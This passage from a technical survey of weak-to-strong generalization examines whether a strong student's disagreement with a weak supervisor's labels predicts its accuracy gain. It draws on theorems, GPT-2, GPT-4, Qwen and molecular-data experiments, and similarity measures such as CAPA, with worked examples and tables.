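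That term is negative when the student tends to move the supervisor's answer away from the part of the truth that the best strong model misses. The student then loses correct information that the supervisor had but the strong model's features cannot express, as in the earlier spelling example. Li and Cai derive this effect exactly for squared error but leave it open for losses such as cross-entropy.

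The check is good evidence that the projection argument works on real features, and that 100 heads and the available data were enough for it to apply approximately. It does not show that misfit measures improvement on the real task, because the substitute truth contains the strong model's mistakes. Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes", and the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the best strong model 0.3 and the student 0.4. The student is closer than the supervisor to the best strong model, so it counts as an improvement in the check, even though it is further from the right answer.

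| Standard of correctness | Supervisor's loss minus student's loss |
|---|---|
| Best strong model's output | +0.32 |
| True answer | −0.56 |

The reverse misfit is 0.19 in both rows. The student moved away from the right answer, but when measured against the best strong model, it seems to have gained more than its misfit.

The check also cannot correct a forecast when true labels are missing, because training the best strong model requires them. If the labels are available, subtracting the gain against the substitute truth from the gain against the true labels gives a direct estimate of the identity's last term. Reporting that number for each dataset would show how much correct information each student dropped, which the combined plot does not show.

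## Full fine-tuning, where the student can learn the supervisor's errors

A frozen student keeps some misfit because no head can reproduce all of the weak labels. A fully fine-tuned student can usually learn to reproduce them all, so if it still disagrees with its supervisor, that is mainly because training stopped or the labels ran out too soon. The projection theorem does not cover fully fine-tuned students.

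### Misfit and gain during one training run

In this invented example, a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A student trains on the supervisor's labels for a long time, and we test it on these questions at five points during training.

| Stage | Supervisor's mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Disagreement rate | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (guessing) | 15 | 35 | 50% | −20 points |
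| Task partly learned | 13 | 13 | 26% | 0 |
| Highest accuracy | 12 | 4 | 16% | +8 points |
| Copying mistakes | 5 | 1 | 6% | +4 points |
| Complete imitation | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Disagreement falls from each row to the next. Up to the third row, it falls mostly because the student makes fewer mistakes where the supervisor was right, so the gain rises. After that, the student mostly learns the supervisor's mistakes, and the gain falls. Someone without true labels can measure only the disagreement rate, so they can't tell when the gain peaks.

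Squared error behaves differently in the copying phase. Suppose the student has learned the task perfectly and then moves in a straight line from the truth towards the supervisor. Halfway along, its squared distance from each is a quarter of the supervisor's squared error, so the misfit is 25% of that error and the gain is 75%. On a plot of gain against misfit, such a run starts below the diagonal and later rises above it, so a single student may be on the diagonal only because training stopped as the run crossed it.

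Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a run of this kind in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The ground truth, the supervisor and the student are all models that apply the same nonlinear function to a weighted sum of 200 inputs, so the student can copy the supervisor exactly. To represent better pretraining, they started the student's weights closer to the true ones. They then trained the student on the supervisor's labels for 2,000 steps. Students with good starting weights quickly moved closer to the truth, levelled off, and then drifted slowly back towards the supervisor's error. A student with poor starting weights never outperformed its supervisor.

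The simulation is better evidence that students drift back than that they overtake the supervisor, because the two best students were closer to the true weights than the supervisor before training began. The supervisor's weights had a correlation of 0.5 with the true ones, a distance of 1. Those two students started with correlations of 0.7 and 0.9, or distances of about 0.77 and 0.45.

### Agreement in the GPT-4 experiments

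Agreement between student and supervisor often exceeded the supervisor's accuracy. Burns and colleagues found this for every task and model size. On a task with two possible answers, this means the student copied more mistakes from the supervisor than it made on questions the supervisor got right.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors less. The trend was strongest on questions where the supervisor was wrong, and also appeared when the team measured cross-entropy instead of how often answers matched. The team found this surprising because larger models have more capacity to imitate and none of these runs used early stopping. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting another model's errors when fine-tuning data is limited. Earlier researchers had reported something similar in knowledge distillation, where one model trains on another's outputs.

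This is the best evidence so far that misfit can track gain in fully fine-tuned models, but part of the result is true by definition. When a question has two possible answers and the supervisor gets it wrong, a student that disagrees must be right. Lower agreement on those questions therefore means higher accuracy on them, and identifying them requires true labels. Overall agreement is the useful measurement for a forecast, and it also fell as the gap between student and supervisor grew, but ranking the students by size would have given much the same forecast.

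The size of the gain varied a lot between tasks that showed the same trend. In reward modelling, larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) was the lowest of any task.

The trend may not carry over to human supervisors either. Burns and colleagues point out that their models were never trained to imitate smaller models, whereas future models will have been trained on a great deal of human writing. Such a model might easily predict human errors and quickly learn to copy them. Its misfit would then shrink sooner, along with any gain.

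### Overfitting before the end of one epoch

When the two models were close in size, the student's accuracy usually rose throughout training. With larger gaps, it often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data). The student was learning the supervisor's errors as a general pattern and applying it to new questions. It could not have been memorising repeated examples, because it had not yet seen any example twice.

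Burns and colleagues estimated the harm by using true labels to pick the best point in each training run. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling, compared with 15 in the language tasks. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy test scores is partly due to luck.

On the language tasks, stopping training based on held-out weak labels also produced a less accurate student than the best stopping point. That rule selects the student that agrees most with its supervisor on new examples, which is roughly the student with the least misfit. So the student with the least misfit was not the most accurate. Choosing the student with the most misfit would be worse, since misfit is usually largest before the student has learned anything.

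Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a student on weak labels, then used true labels to train a new head on its features. The new head was noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student, so the features evidently still held some correct information after the outputs had taken on the supervisor's mistakes. Misfit doesn't capture that information because it measures only the outputs.

### The confidence loss

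To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for trusting its own answers. In a simplified form,

$$\text{loss} = \beta\,\text{CE}(w, s) + (1-\beta)\,\text{CE}(\hat{s}, s).$$

CE is cross-entropy, with the training target as its first argument, $w$ is the weak label, $s$ is the student's probability of "yes", and $\hat{s}$ is the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so this loss is the same as training towards the mixture $\beta w + (1-\beta)\hat{s}$.

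For example, suppose the weak label is 0.3 and the student currently outputs 0.8. Ordinary training pulls it towards 0.3, which would change its answer from "yes" to "no". With $\beta = 0.5$, the target is 0.65 whether or not "yes" is correct, so the student can keep that answer.

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It also lowered agreement, mainly because students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which on a two-answer task means the student corrected more than half of its supervisor's mistakes. Overfitting also decreased. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, early stopping on true labels instead of weak ones added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 under ordinary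 training.

We can't conclude that disagreement itself caused the gain. The earlier student is 78% accurate and disagrees with its 70% accurate supervisor on 12% of questions. If we flip the student's answers on a random tenth of the questions, disagreement rises to 19.6%, but accuracy falls to 72.4%, so the gain drops from 8 points to 2.4.

The confidence loss adds disagreement only where the student already leans away from the label, which helps if the student is usually right in those cases. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that preventing a student from copying the labels can raise its accuracy when its own judgement is better. The confidence loss made smaller students slightly worse than ordinary training did, which fits this reading.

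Xu and colleagues later tested the confidence loss on fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen models that judged chatbot replies. The loss raised accuracy for all six pairs of models on a helpfulness dataset but lowered it for five of the six on a harmlessness dataset. No change was larger than 1.7 percentage points, so the large improvement in the GPT-4 experiments seems to depend on the task or on a very wide gap between the models.

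### A theorem for an average over supervisors

The theorem of Xu and colleagues also applies to full fine-tuning, because it requires neither convexity nor realizability. It holds on average over the supervisors that different training data or random seeds could have produced, and over their students.

Start from the exact identity for squared error, in which gain is misfit plus the cross term $2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-s)(s-w)]$. Fix one trained student and consider all the supervisors that could have led to it. Let $\bar{w}$ be their average output on each input, weighted by how likely each supervisor is. The factor $y-s$ is the same for all of them, so averaging replaces $w$ with $\bar{w}$:

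$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-s)(s-\bar{w})].$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the cross term:

$$\text{gain} \ge \text{misfit} - \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = 2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(s-y)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(s-\bar{w})^2]}.$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ is zero when the student's output equals $\bar{w}$ on every input. The same step shows that the gain is at most the misfit plus $\varepsilon$, so the gain equals the misfit when $\varepsilon$ is zero.

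For example, suppose the student outputs 0.5 on an input where the truth is 0.8. Suppose also that two supervisors, one that outputs 1 and one that outputs 0, were equally likely to have produced this student. Their average output is 0.5, the same as the student's, so the residual is zero.

| Supervisor's output | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
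| 0 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average gain equals the average misfit, even though the student is worse than the first supervisor. Someone who has trained only one pair of models cannot tell which row describes that pair.

Without true labels, nobody can compute the residual either, because it includes the student's own error. The residual also depends on how much one can infer about the supervisor from the student's weights. If the weights determine the supervisor completely, then $\bar{w}=w$ and the residual becomes $2\sqrt{\text{student's error}\times\text{misfit}}$. The triangle inequality already gives the resulting bound for any two models, even if neither trained on the other's labels. A fully fine-tuned model's weights may well contain detailed information about its training labels, so in practice the theorem could give little more than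 this bound.

The ideal case, where $s=\bar{w}$, has a further limit. Over many runs, the students' average output equals the supervisors' average output, so the students keep every error the supervisors share and lose only errors that vary from one supervisor to the next. If every small model misreads sarcasm, the ideal student misreads it too. A student can correct shared errors only through the cross term.

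### An example where larger students have less misfit

Xu and colleagues work out an example in which the residual disappears. The supervisor is a linear function of $d$ inputs, and its weights are random, with a variance of $B$. The student computes many random features of the same inputs and trains only a head on $n$ weak labels, with a penalty on large weights. There are fewer labels than inputs. As the models and the dataset grow in proportion and the student becomes much wider than the supervisor, misfit falls towards

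$$B\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right),$$

while the residual shrinks to zero. The gain therefore approaches the same value. With $B=1$ and 60 labels for every 100 inputs, both approach 0.4.

This is because $n$ labels determine the supervisor's weights in only $n$ of the $d$ directions. The student copies the supervisor in those directions and outputs almost nothing in the others, where the supervisor's weights are random.

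This supervisor is extremely poor because the fixed part of its weights stays bounded as $d$ grows, so in the limit nearly all of its output is random variation unrelated to the truth. Its error exceeds that of a model that always outputs zero by $B$. The student's error exceeds that of the zero model by $Bn/d$, so the student improves on its supervisor but is still worse than always outputting zero. The example shows that misfit and residual can differ, which the theorem alone does not establish. It doesn't show a student using good features to recover a task from partly correct labels.

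The linear example also keeps the student's features frozen, so the fairest comparison is with the GPT-2 students in which only the heads were trained. Their misfit rose with size. Both results can hold because size means different things in them. A wider student in the linear example has more random features of the same inputs, which bring it closer to the best available copy of the supervisor, whereas a larger GPT-2 model has different, and perhaps better, features from pretraining. In the GPT-4 experiments, misfit also rose with student size, even under full fine-tuning. Someone forecasting from misfit therefore can't assume that a larger student will have more of it or less.

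### Fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen models

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues updated every parameter. GPT-2 supervised its three larger relatives, and Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B. On Amazon reviews, they trained supervisors and students on five separate sets of 10,000 examples, with four random seeds. These repeated runs let them split each student's loss into bias, which is the error of the average prediction over all runs, and variance, which measures how much the runs differ.

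Bias was much larger than variance, and larger students improved mainly by having less bias. In the theorem's ideal case, every student would have the same bias as the supervisors, so most of the benefit of a larger student in these runs must have come from something that case does not cover.

Xu and colleagues also trained students on the combined predictions of several supervisors, as a substitute for the average $\bar{w}$, which they could not compute. These students had a lower loss than students with a single supervisor, and the difference was smaller for larger students. The result agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it, since combined predictions are usually more accurate and better labels would help a student under almost any theory. The combination also includes all the supervisors, while $\bar{w}$ is an average over those that could have produced one particular student.

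Qwen-14B had a higher loss than Qwen-7B on the Amazon reviews. Xu and colleagues suggest that a very capable student may reduce its misfit too far and so lose some of the gain. That is plausible for a model that can copy its supervisor, but they don't report the two students' misfits, so the explanation is untested.

Neither the paper nor its appendix plots misfit against gain for any of these runs. The procedure recorded both models' predictions on every test example, so such a plot would have required no further training. The experiments show that fully fine-tuned students can improve on their supervisors, but not whether the gain equals the misfit.

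### Reverse cross-entropy

Ordinary cross-entropy puts the weak label first. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the two, which for a yes-or-no question gives

$$\text{RCE} = -s\ln w - (1-s)\ln(1-w).$$

Reverse cross-entropy equals the reverse misfit plus the entropy of the student's output, so minimising it also pushes the student to be confident. The loss is linear in the student's output $s$, so it is lowest when $s$ is 0 or 1. If the weak label is 0.6, the best output is 1. A student that minimised this loss perfectly would give the same answers as its supervisor, with complete confidence. With that label, its reverse misfit would be −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, but its disagreement rate and accuracy gain would both be zero, so the choice of loss alone can produce a large KL misfit.

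Yao and colleagues extend their guarantee for reverse KL to this loss in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The guarantee does not cover full fine-tuning, because their student trains only a head on a fixed representation.

Xu and colleagues got mixed results when they fine-tuned the whole model. On the helpfulness data, students trained with reverse cross-entropy were more accurate than those trained with ordinary cross-entropy for all six pairs of models, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. On the harmlessness data, they were more accurate for only one pair. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they were far less accurate, at 44.7% against 61.7% for one student and 54.6% against 66.7% for another.

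Losses that combine the two directions usually did best. One of them uses reverse cross-entropy where the supervisor is unsure and ordinary cross-entropy elsewhere. But the published scores for the combined losses are the best of several settings, and the two plain losses had no such settings, which could account for some of the smaller differences.

Reverse cross-entropy had a clearer advantage when the team made the weak labels less confident without changing which answer they favoured. At the most extreme setting, a label of 0.9 became 0.5004. Accuracy fell rapidly under ordinary cross-entropy but stayed high under the reverse loss. With labels like these, a student that outputs 0.5 for every question has almost no KL misfit but has learned nothing about the task. Low misfit therefore does not prove that a student has learned its supervisor's answers or its mistakes.

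### Pretraining and features that change during training

Whether a student learns the task before the supervisor's errors depends partly on what it learned in pretraining. Yao and colleagues tested this using 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining, as students. The supervisors were models from the same two families with about a billion parameters, and the tasks were again to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. Students from early in pretraining did worse than their supervisors. Later students did better than theirs, and accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated.

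An early student could disagree with the supervisor because it can't do the task, and a late one could disagree equally often because it does the task better than the supervisor. The experiment tracks accuracy, not disagreement, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The paper also describes the students as linear heads on frozen models, so the result is evidence about the quality of pretrained features and doesn't show how quickly a fully fine-tuned student learns the supervisor's errors.

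*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a student whose features change. In its model, the true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and the supervisor has learned only one part. The student is a two-layer network with a group of units for each task. For the supervisor's task, pretraining has narrowed down where the right feature lies but hasn't identified it. The paper proves that training on the supervisor's outputs leads many of the units for that task to the right feature, while the units for other tasks keep theirs. The proof requires inputs concentrated on the supervisor's task and a nonlinear transformation of the weak labels, so it doesn't describe ordinary fine-tuning.

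In their simulation with two tasks, the successful units for the supervised task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct feature, where 1 is perfect. Those for the other task stayed at about 1.

In this theory, the student surpasses its supervisor by keeping abilities that the supervisor never had. The theorem does not guarantee that the student will be more accurate on the supervisor's own task, because the supervisor's errors limit the student's guaranteed alignment there. If the student also kept its outputs for the other tasks, those outputs would increase both the misfit and the gain in total reward.

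However, the proof covers only the features. Awano and Suzuki note that fitting the output weights to the weak labels would push the contributions of the other tasks towards zero, since the supervisor gives no signal about them. The student would then match its supervisor more closely and lose abilities it had before training. They suggest penalising movement of the output weights away from their starting values, but have not analysed whether this would work.

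## Across tasks and model pairs: similarity before training and gain after it

Most of the comparisons so far kept the task fixed and varied the student. But someone deciding which tasks to give a weak supervisor has to compare tasks. The supervisor's accuracy, its typical mistakes and the student's knowledge all change from task to task, so a relation that ranks students correctly may still rank tasks wrongly.

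### What one line across tasks requires

On a two-answer task, the accuracy gain is $D(2q-1)$, where $D$ is the disagreement rate and $q$ is the share of disagreements in which the student is right. Tasks therefore fall on one straight line through zero only if $q$ is the same for all of them. In this invented example, it isn't:

| Task | Disagreement rate | $q$ | Accuracy gain | Gain if $q$ were always 0.8 |
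|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.9 | +8 points | +6 points |
| B | 15% | 0.7 | +6 points | +9 points |
| C | 20% | 0.5 | 0 | +12 points |

The order can be right even if $q$ is not constant, but task C would overtake task A if task C's $q$ were above 0.7. With more than two possible answers, the share of questions on which the two models give different wrong answers also has to stay in proportion to $D$.

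### Correcting for chance agreement

Raw agreement is a poor way to compare tasks because it depends heavily on their difficulty. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so on a two-answer task they agree 82% of the time. Two independent models with 60% accuracy agree only 52% of the time. The second pair looks much less similar, even though both pairs agree exactly as often as expected by chance.

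Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with humans, corrects for this. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies, then

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they get exactly the same questions right. The 90% pair would have a value of 0.5 if its models agreed on 91% of questions, and the 60% pair would if its models agreed on 76%.

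Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend this measure in two ways. Their version, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers. It has the same form as error consistency, but with

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)\Big], \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{m-1}\Big].$$

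Here $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities the models assign to option $o$, $m$ is the number of options, and $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities they assign to the right answer. The observed term is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

For example, suppose two models answer two questions, each with two options. One model gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct only on the first question. Both models choose the first option each time, so their error consistency is 1. Their observed probabilistic agreement is 0.61, and the agreement expected by chance is 0.505, so their CAPA is 0.21.

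CAPA therefore also depends on confidence. Two identical models that always give their chosen answer a probability of 0.6 and are right 60% of the time have a CAPA of only 0.04. If they were 95% confident and right 95% of the time, it would be 0.45. So a low CAPA on a hard task could mean that the models are unsure, even if they have learned exactly the same things. Both measures also require true labels, or at least good estimates of the models' accuracies.

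### Larger improvements where the models differ more

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language datasets from the original weak-to-strong experiments, for 180 runs. For each dataset, they split 10,000 training examples between supervisor and student, and used another 1,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. They trained with low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's features with less compute than full fine-tuning, and added the confidence loss from the GPT-4 experiments.

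"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" used CAPA to measure the similarity between the fine-tuned supervisor and the starting student on the validation set, before weak-to-strong training. Students tended to improve more on the test set when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation was −0.35 (p < 0.01).

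Improvement here is the trained student's accuracy minus the starting student's, so a student that only copied a better supervisor would also improve. On average, the starting student was 75.1% accurate, the supervisor 79.2% and the trained student 82.5%. Perfect imitation would therefore have produced 4.1 of the 7.4 points of improvement without any gain over the supervisor.

The correlation of −0.35 is more relevant to the gain over the supervisor because it holds fixed the accuracy difference between the supervisor and the starting student. The gain is the student's improvement minus that difference, so once the difference is fixed, improvement and gain have the same correlation with similarity. But a correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation, compared with 72% for −0.85, and the supervisor's own error is still a possible confounder.

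The 180 runs are not fully independent. Goel and colleagues note that similarity depends mostly on the task and varies little between model pairs on the same task. The experiment is therefore good evidence that similarity can help rank tasks by expected gain, but weak evidence that it can help choose a model pair for a given task. If we treated the runs as only 15 independent observations, one per task, a correlation of −0.85 would still be clearly significant, but one of −0.35 would not.

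The selection of runs may have strengthened the relation too. The team tried three more supervisors but removed them from the analysis after some students became less accurate than they were at the start, because the supervisor was worse than the student. A poor supervisor can differ greatly from its student, so these runs may have combined low similarity with a loss of accuracy. The team also dropped one dataset, HellaSwag, on which accuracies were often below 60%.

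Of the three similarity measures compared, CAPA correlated most strongly with improvement, but error consistency did nearly as well. This makes it less likely that CAPA's dependence on confidence produced the result. The third measure, one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, compares two sets of probabilities without correcting for accuracy. It showed the same trend with more noise, and it is the closest of the three to an uncorrected KL misfit.

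### Similarity before training and misfit after it

The projection theory and the version by Xu and colleagues that averages over supervisors both concern the disagreement that remains after training. Neither predicts anything from similarity before training alone, because the outcome also depends on which of the supervisor's answers the student adopts.

Suppose that before training, a student and its supervisor disagree on 20% of questions, and the supervisor is right in 60% of those disagreements. On these questions, training might leave the student's answers unchanged, make it copy all of the supervisor's answers, or make it adopt 90% of the supervisor's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The results below assume that the student's other answers stay the same.

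| Student after training | Disagreement after training | Improvement over starting student | Gain over supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20% | 0 | −4 points |
| Selective | 5.2% | +6.8 points | +2.8 points |
| Complete copy | 0% | +4 points | 0 |

Similarity before training is identical in all three rows. It limits how much the two models could learn from each other. Misfit after training is what the student did not copy from the supervisor. Two models can differ greatly before training and have a small misfit afterward if the student learns most of what the supervisor has learned.

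Goel and colleagues did not compare the misfit after training with the gain, but their averages allow a rough estimate. They sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether the strong model, trained on true labels, was right. The shares below follow from the models' average accuracies.

| Which model is right | Share of questions | Trained student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
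| Both | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| Only the strong model trained on true labels | 10.0% | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor | 2.9% | 42.2% |
| Neither | 10.8% | 12.2% |

By this estimate, the trained student corrected its supervisor on about 8.5% of questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on about 3.8%, so the disagreement rate was about 12% and $q$ was about 0.7. The gain would then be 4.7 points, but it is 3.3 points when calculated from the reported accuracies. The two differ because the shares vary between tasks and the averages don't combine exactly. Either way, the gain was less than half the disagreement rate.

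### A higher ceiling

The strong model trained on true labels, which is the usual ceiling, was 86.3% accurate, 11.2 points above the starting student. Goel and colleagues argue that the real ceiling is higher, since the supervisor correctly answers some questions that this model gets wrong. At least one of the two was right on 89.2% of questions. The average student recovered about 46% of the gap between the supervisor and the usual ceiling, but 33% of the gap between the supervisor and the higher one.

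However, combining any two imperfect models this way raises the ceiling. The team found that retraining on a different half of the data changes about 11% of a model's predictions. On two-answer tasks, if two equally accurate models disagree on 11% of questions, each is right on half of those, so the share of questions that at least one gets right is 5.5 percentage points higher than either model's accuracy. A second copy of the strong model could therefore have raised the ceiling by more than the weak supervisor did. To reach such a ceiling, a student would have to pick the correct answer whenever the two models disagree.

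There is better evidence that students learn some facts from their supervisors. On new questions, trained students correctly answered 42.2% of those that only the supervisor had got right, against 12.2% of those that both models had got wrong. Random changes between training runs probably explain part of the difference, since questions that one model can answer are likely to be easier. On their own training questions, students correctly answered 59% of those that only the supervisor had got right, so much of what they learned from the supervisor there did not carry over to new questions.

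### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues found the largest contrast between kinds of task. With ordinary fine-tuning, larger students agreed less with their supervisors on all three kinds of task, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) did not follow one pattern.

| Task family | Agreement with larger students | PGR with larger students |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Falls | Rises, often to above 50% |
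| Chess puzzles | Falls | Falls for a given supervisor |
| Reward modelling | Falls | Stays low, usually around 10% |

We therefore can't tell from a rise in disagreement whether a student is recovering more of its potential. On chess, PGR may have fallen partly because larger students have higher ceilings, but the gain was disappointing too. Under the smallest supervisors, accuracy barely changed with student size even as disagreement grew.

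Some of the extra disagreement may come from larger students choosing different bad moves. Fine-tuning on poor labels can also damage skills the student already has. The models had seen chess games in pretraining, and some large students did worse after training on a much weaker supervisor's moves than with no fine-tuning. Such a student can still show a gain over its supervisor, even though fine-tuning made it worse.

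On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues raised PGR by using smaller steps between models, especially for the largest students. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, with two intermediate models before the final student. In preliminary tests, this method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. The chess result is some evidence against a general rule that a larger difference between supervisor and student is better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because the intermediate supervisors were also more accurate.

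The team also raised the low PGR on reward modelling by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which reply people preferred. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even after they gave the ceiling model the same preparation. When they also used true labels to choose when to stop training, PGR reached about 30–40%. The same task can therefore have a very different $q$ once the student represents it better.

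### Supervisors with the same accuracy and different mistakes

Burns and colleagues isolated the effect of the supervisor's mistakes by creating artificial weak labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. In one test, they trained linear heads on frozen features from a science question dataset. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce its mistakes and hardly improved on it. When they flipped true labels at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

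They also tried flipping the labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, or those on which the strong ceiling model was most or least confident. Again, PGR varied widely at the same label accuracy. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's answer to the text of each question, which made the answer trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

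Random mistakes can even reverse the relation between disagreement and gain. If a student's mistakes are independent of its supervisor's, and their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, then

$$D = a+b-2ab.$$

With a supervisor that is 70% accurate, a student that is 80% accurate disagrees with it on 38% of questions and gains 10 points. A student at 90% disagrees on 34% and gains 20 points, and a perfect student disagrees on 30% and gains 30. Greater disagreement means a smaller gain here because all the students reject most of the supervisor's mistakes, and the extra disagreement comes from the students' own mistakes. When the supervisor makes systematic mistakes that students tend to copy, greater disagreement can mean a larger gain. Pooling tasks with both kinds of supervisor would mix a positive relation with a negative one.

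### Differences in the models' features

If the difference between two models causes the gain, some mechanism should connect their features before training to the student's errors afterwards. *Discrepancies are Virtue* proposes one for regression with frozen features, when the supervisor's errors come mainly from noise in its training labels.

In the paper's example, both models identify a car's make, the supervisor from its shape and the student from its logo. Noisy training labels lead the supervisor to misclassify cars of certain shapes. For the student, which uses only logos, these mistakes are like random noise and average out over enough weak labels. If both models used the shape, the student could learn the same mistakes.

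Let $d_w$ and $d_s$ be the numbers of independent directions in the supervisor's and the student's features, let $o$ be the amount of overlap between the two sets, and let $N$ be the number of weak labels. For Gaussian features, the share of the supervisor's noise-related error that the student inherits is

$$\frac{o+\frac{d_s}{N}(d_w-o)}{d_w}.$$

With 200 supervisor directions, 100 student directions and 1,000 weak labels, the student inherits 14.5% of this error if the overlap is 10 and 50.5% if it is 90. Adding weak labels reduces only the part of the inherited error that comes from outside the overlap. If both models can represent the true function and $N$ is large, the student is close to a projection, so the error it avoids equals its misfit. In this case, a difference in features before training produces both the misfit and the gain.

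The synthetic experiments, which set the overlap directly, support the formula. PGR rose as the overlap fell from 90 to 50 to 10. But when label noise was as small as the errors due to the features, the student sometimes did not outperform its supervisor.

The tests on real images are much weaker evidence for the role of overlap. The two models' features had different widths, so the researchers used a random matrix to match them before measuring the overlap. A random matrix removes any real alignment between the features, so the expected overlap depends only on their dimensions. In the age-estimation experiment, the student had 443 main directions, ResNet50 had 522, and the narrower of the two representations had 768 numbers. The overlap expected by chance is 443 × 522 / 768 = 301.1, and the reported value is 301.06. The same calculation matches the values for the other four supervisors to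 within 0.2%. In a second experiment, on coloured digits, it matches all four values to within 8% if the divisor is the width of the wider representation.

The reported link between low overlap and high PGR on these datasets may therefore reflect the width of the models' representations. Other results, which don't depend on the measured overlap, still support the idea that students average out noise. Adding noise to the true labels raised PGR on both image datasets and on a set of film reviews, where the researchers fine-tuned whole models.

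It also matters which model has the features that the other lacks. Features that only the supervisor has can help, as in the car example, but features that only the student has may go unused, because the weak labels carry no information about the part of the truth those features express. Xue and colleagues measure the overlap between what the student's main features cover and what the supervisor's main features miss. A smaller overlap predicts that the student will come closer to its ceiling. The measure requires no task labels, and it correlated strongly with student performance in tests that included 52 language models and five language tasks. CAPA has the same value if the two models trade places, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds of difference.

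Even with both models fixed, the gain can depend on the data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses tasks where a misleading cue goes with the right answer in some groups of examples but not in others. In its theoretical model, the gain is larger when the two models are less similar, but it also depends on the proportions of these groups in the supervisor's training data and in the student's. The gain is close to its maximum when the proportions are the same in both sets and the models' features overlap little. Changing the proportions in the student's data can reduce the gain even if the overlap doesn't increase.

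## Misfit as a forecast: choosing supervisors and students without true labels

Someone who trains a strong model on weak labels may have to choose between several supervisors, several students, or both. If gain equals misfit, each student's error is its supervisor's error minus the misfit. Charikar and colleagues therefore propose training one student under each supervisor, calculating this difference for each pair, and deploying the student with the lowest result.

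### Ranking supervisors by error minus misfit

They tried the rule on the three molecular datasets, where eight small transformers of different widths supplied labels for a linear head on MolBERT. In the table, the score is the supervisor's squared error minus the misfit, and the error is the student's squared error against the true labels. Both are averages over three splits of the data.

| Supervisor's width | Lipop score | Lipop error | ESOL score | ESOL error | FreeSolv score | FreeSolv error |
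|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 4.78 |
| 64 | 1.06 | 1.14 | −0.25 | 1.52 | 2.91 | 3.84 |
| 48 | 0.97 | 1.13 | −0.36 | 1.46 | 3.00 | 4.52 |
| 32 | 1.06 | 1.13 | −0.30 | 1.66 | −0.16 | 5.00 |
| 24 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 6.50 | 6.59 |
| 16 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 4.86 | 7.36 |
| 12 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 0.01 | 3.44 | 2.98 | 9.51 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 0.26 | 3.42 | 6.76 | 10.45 |

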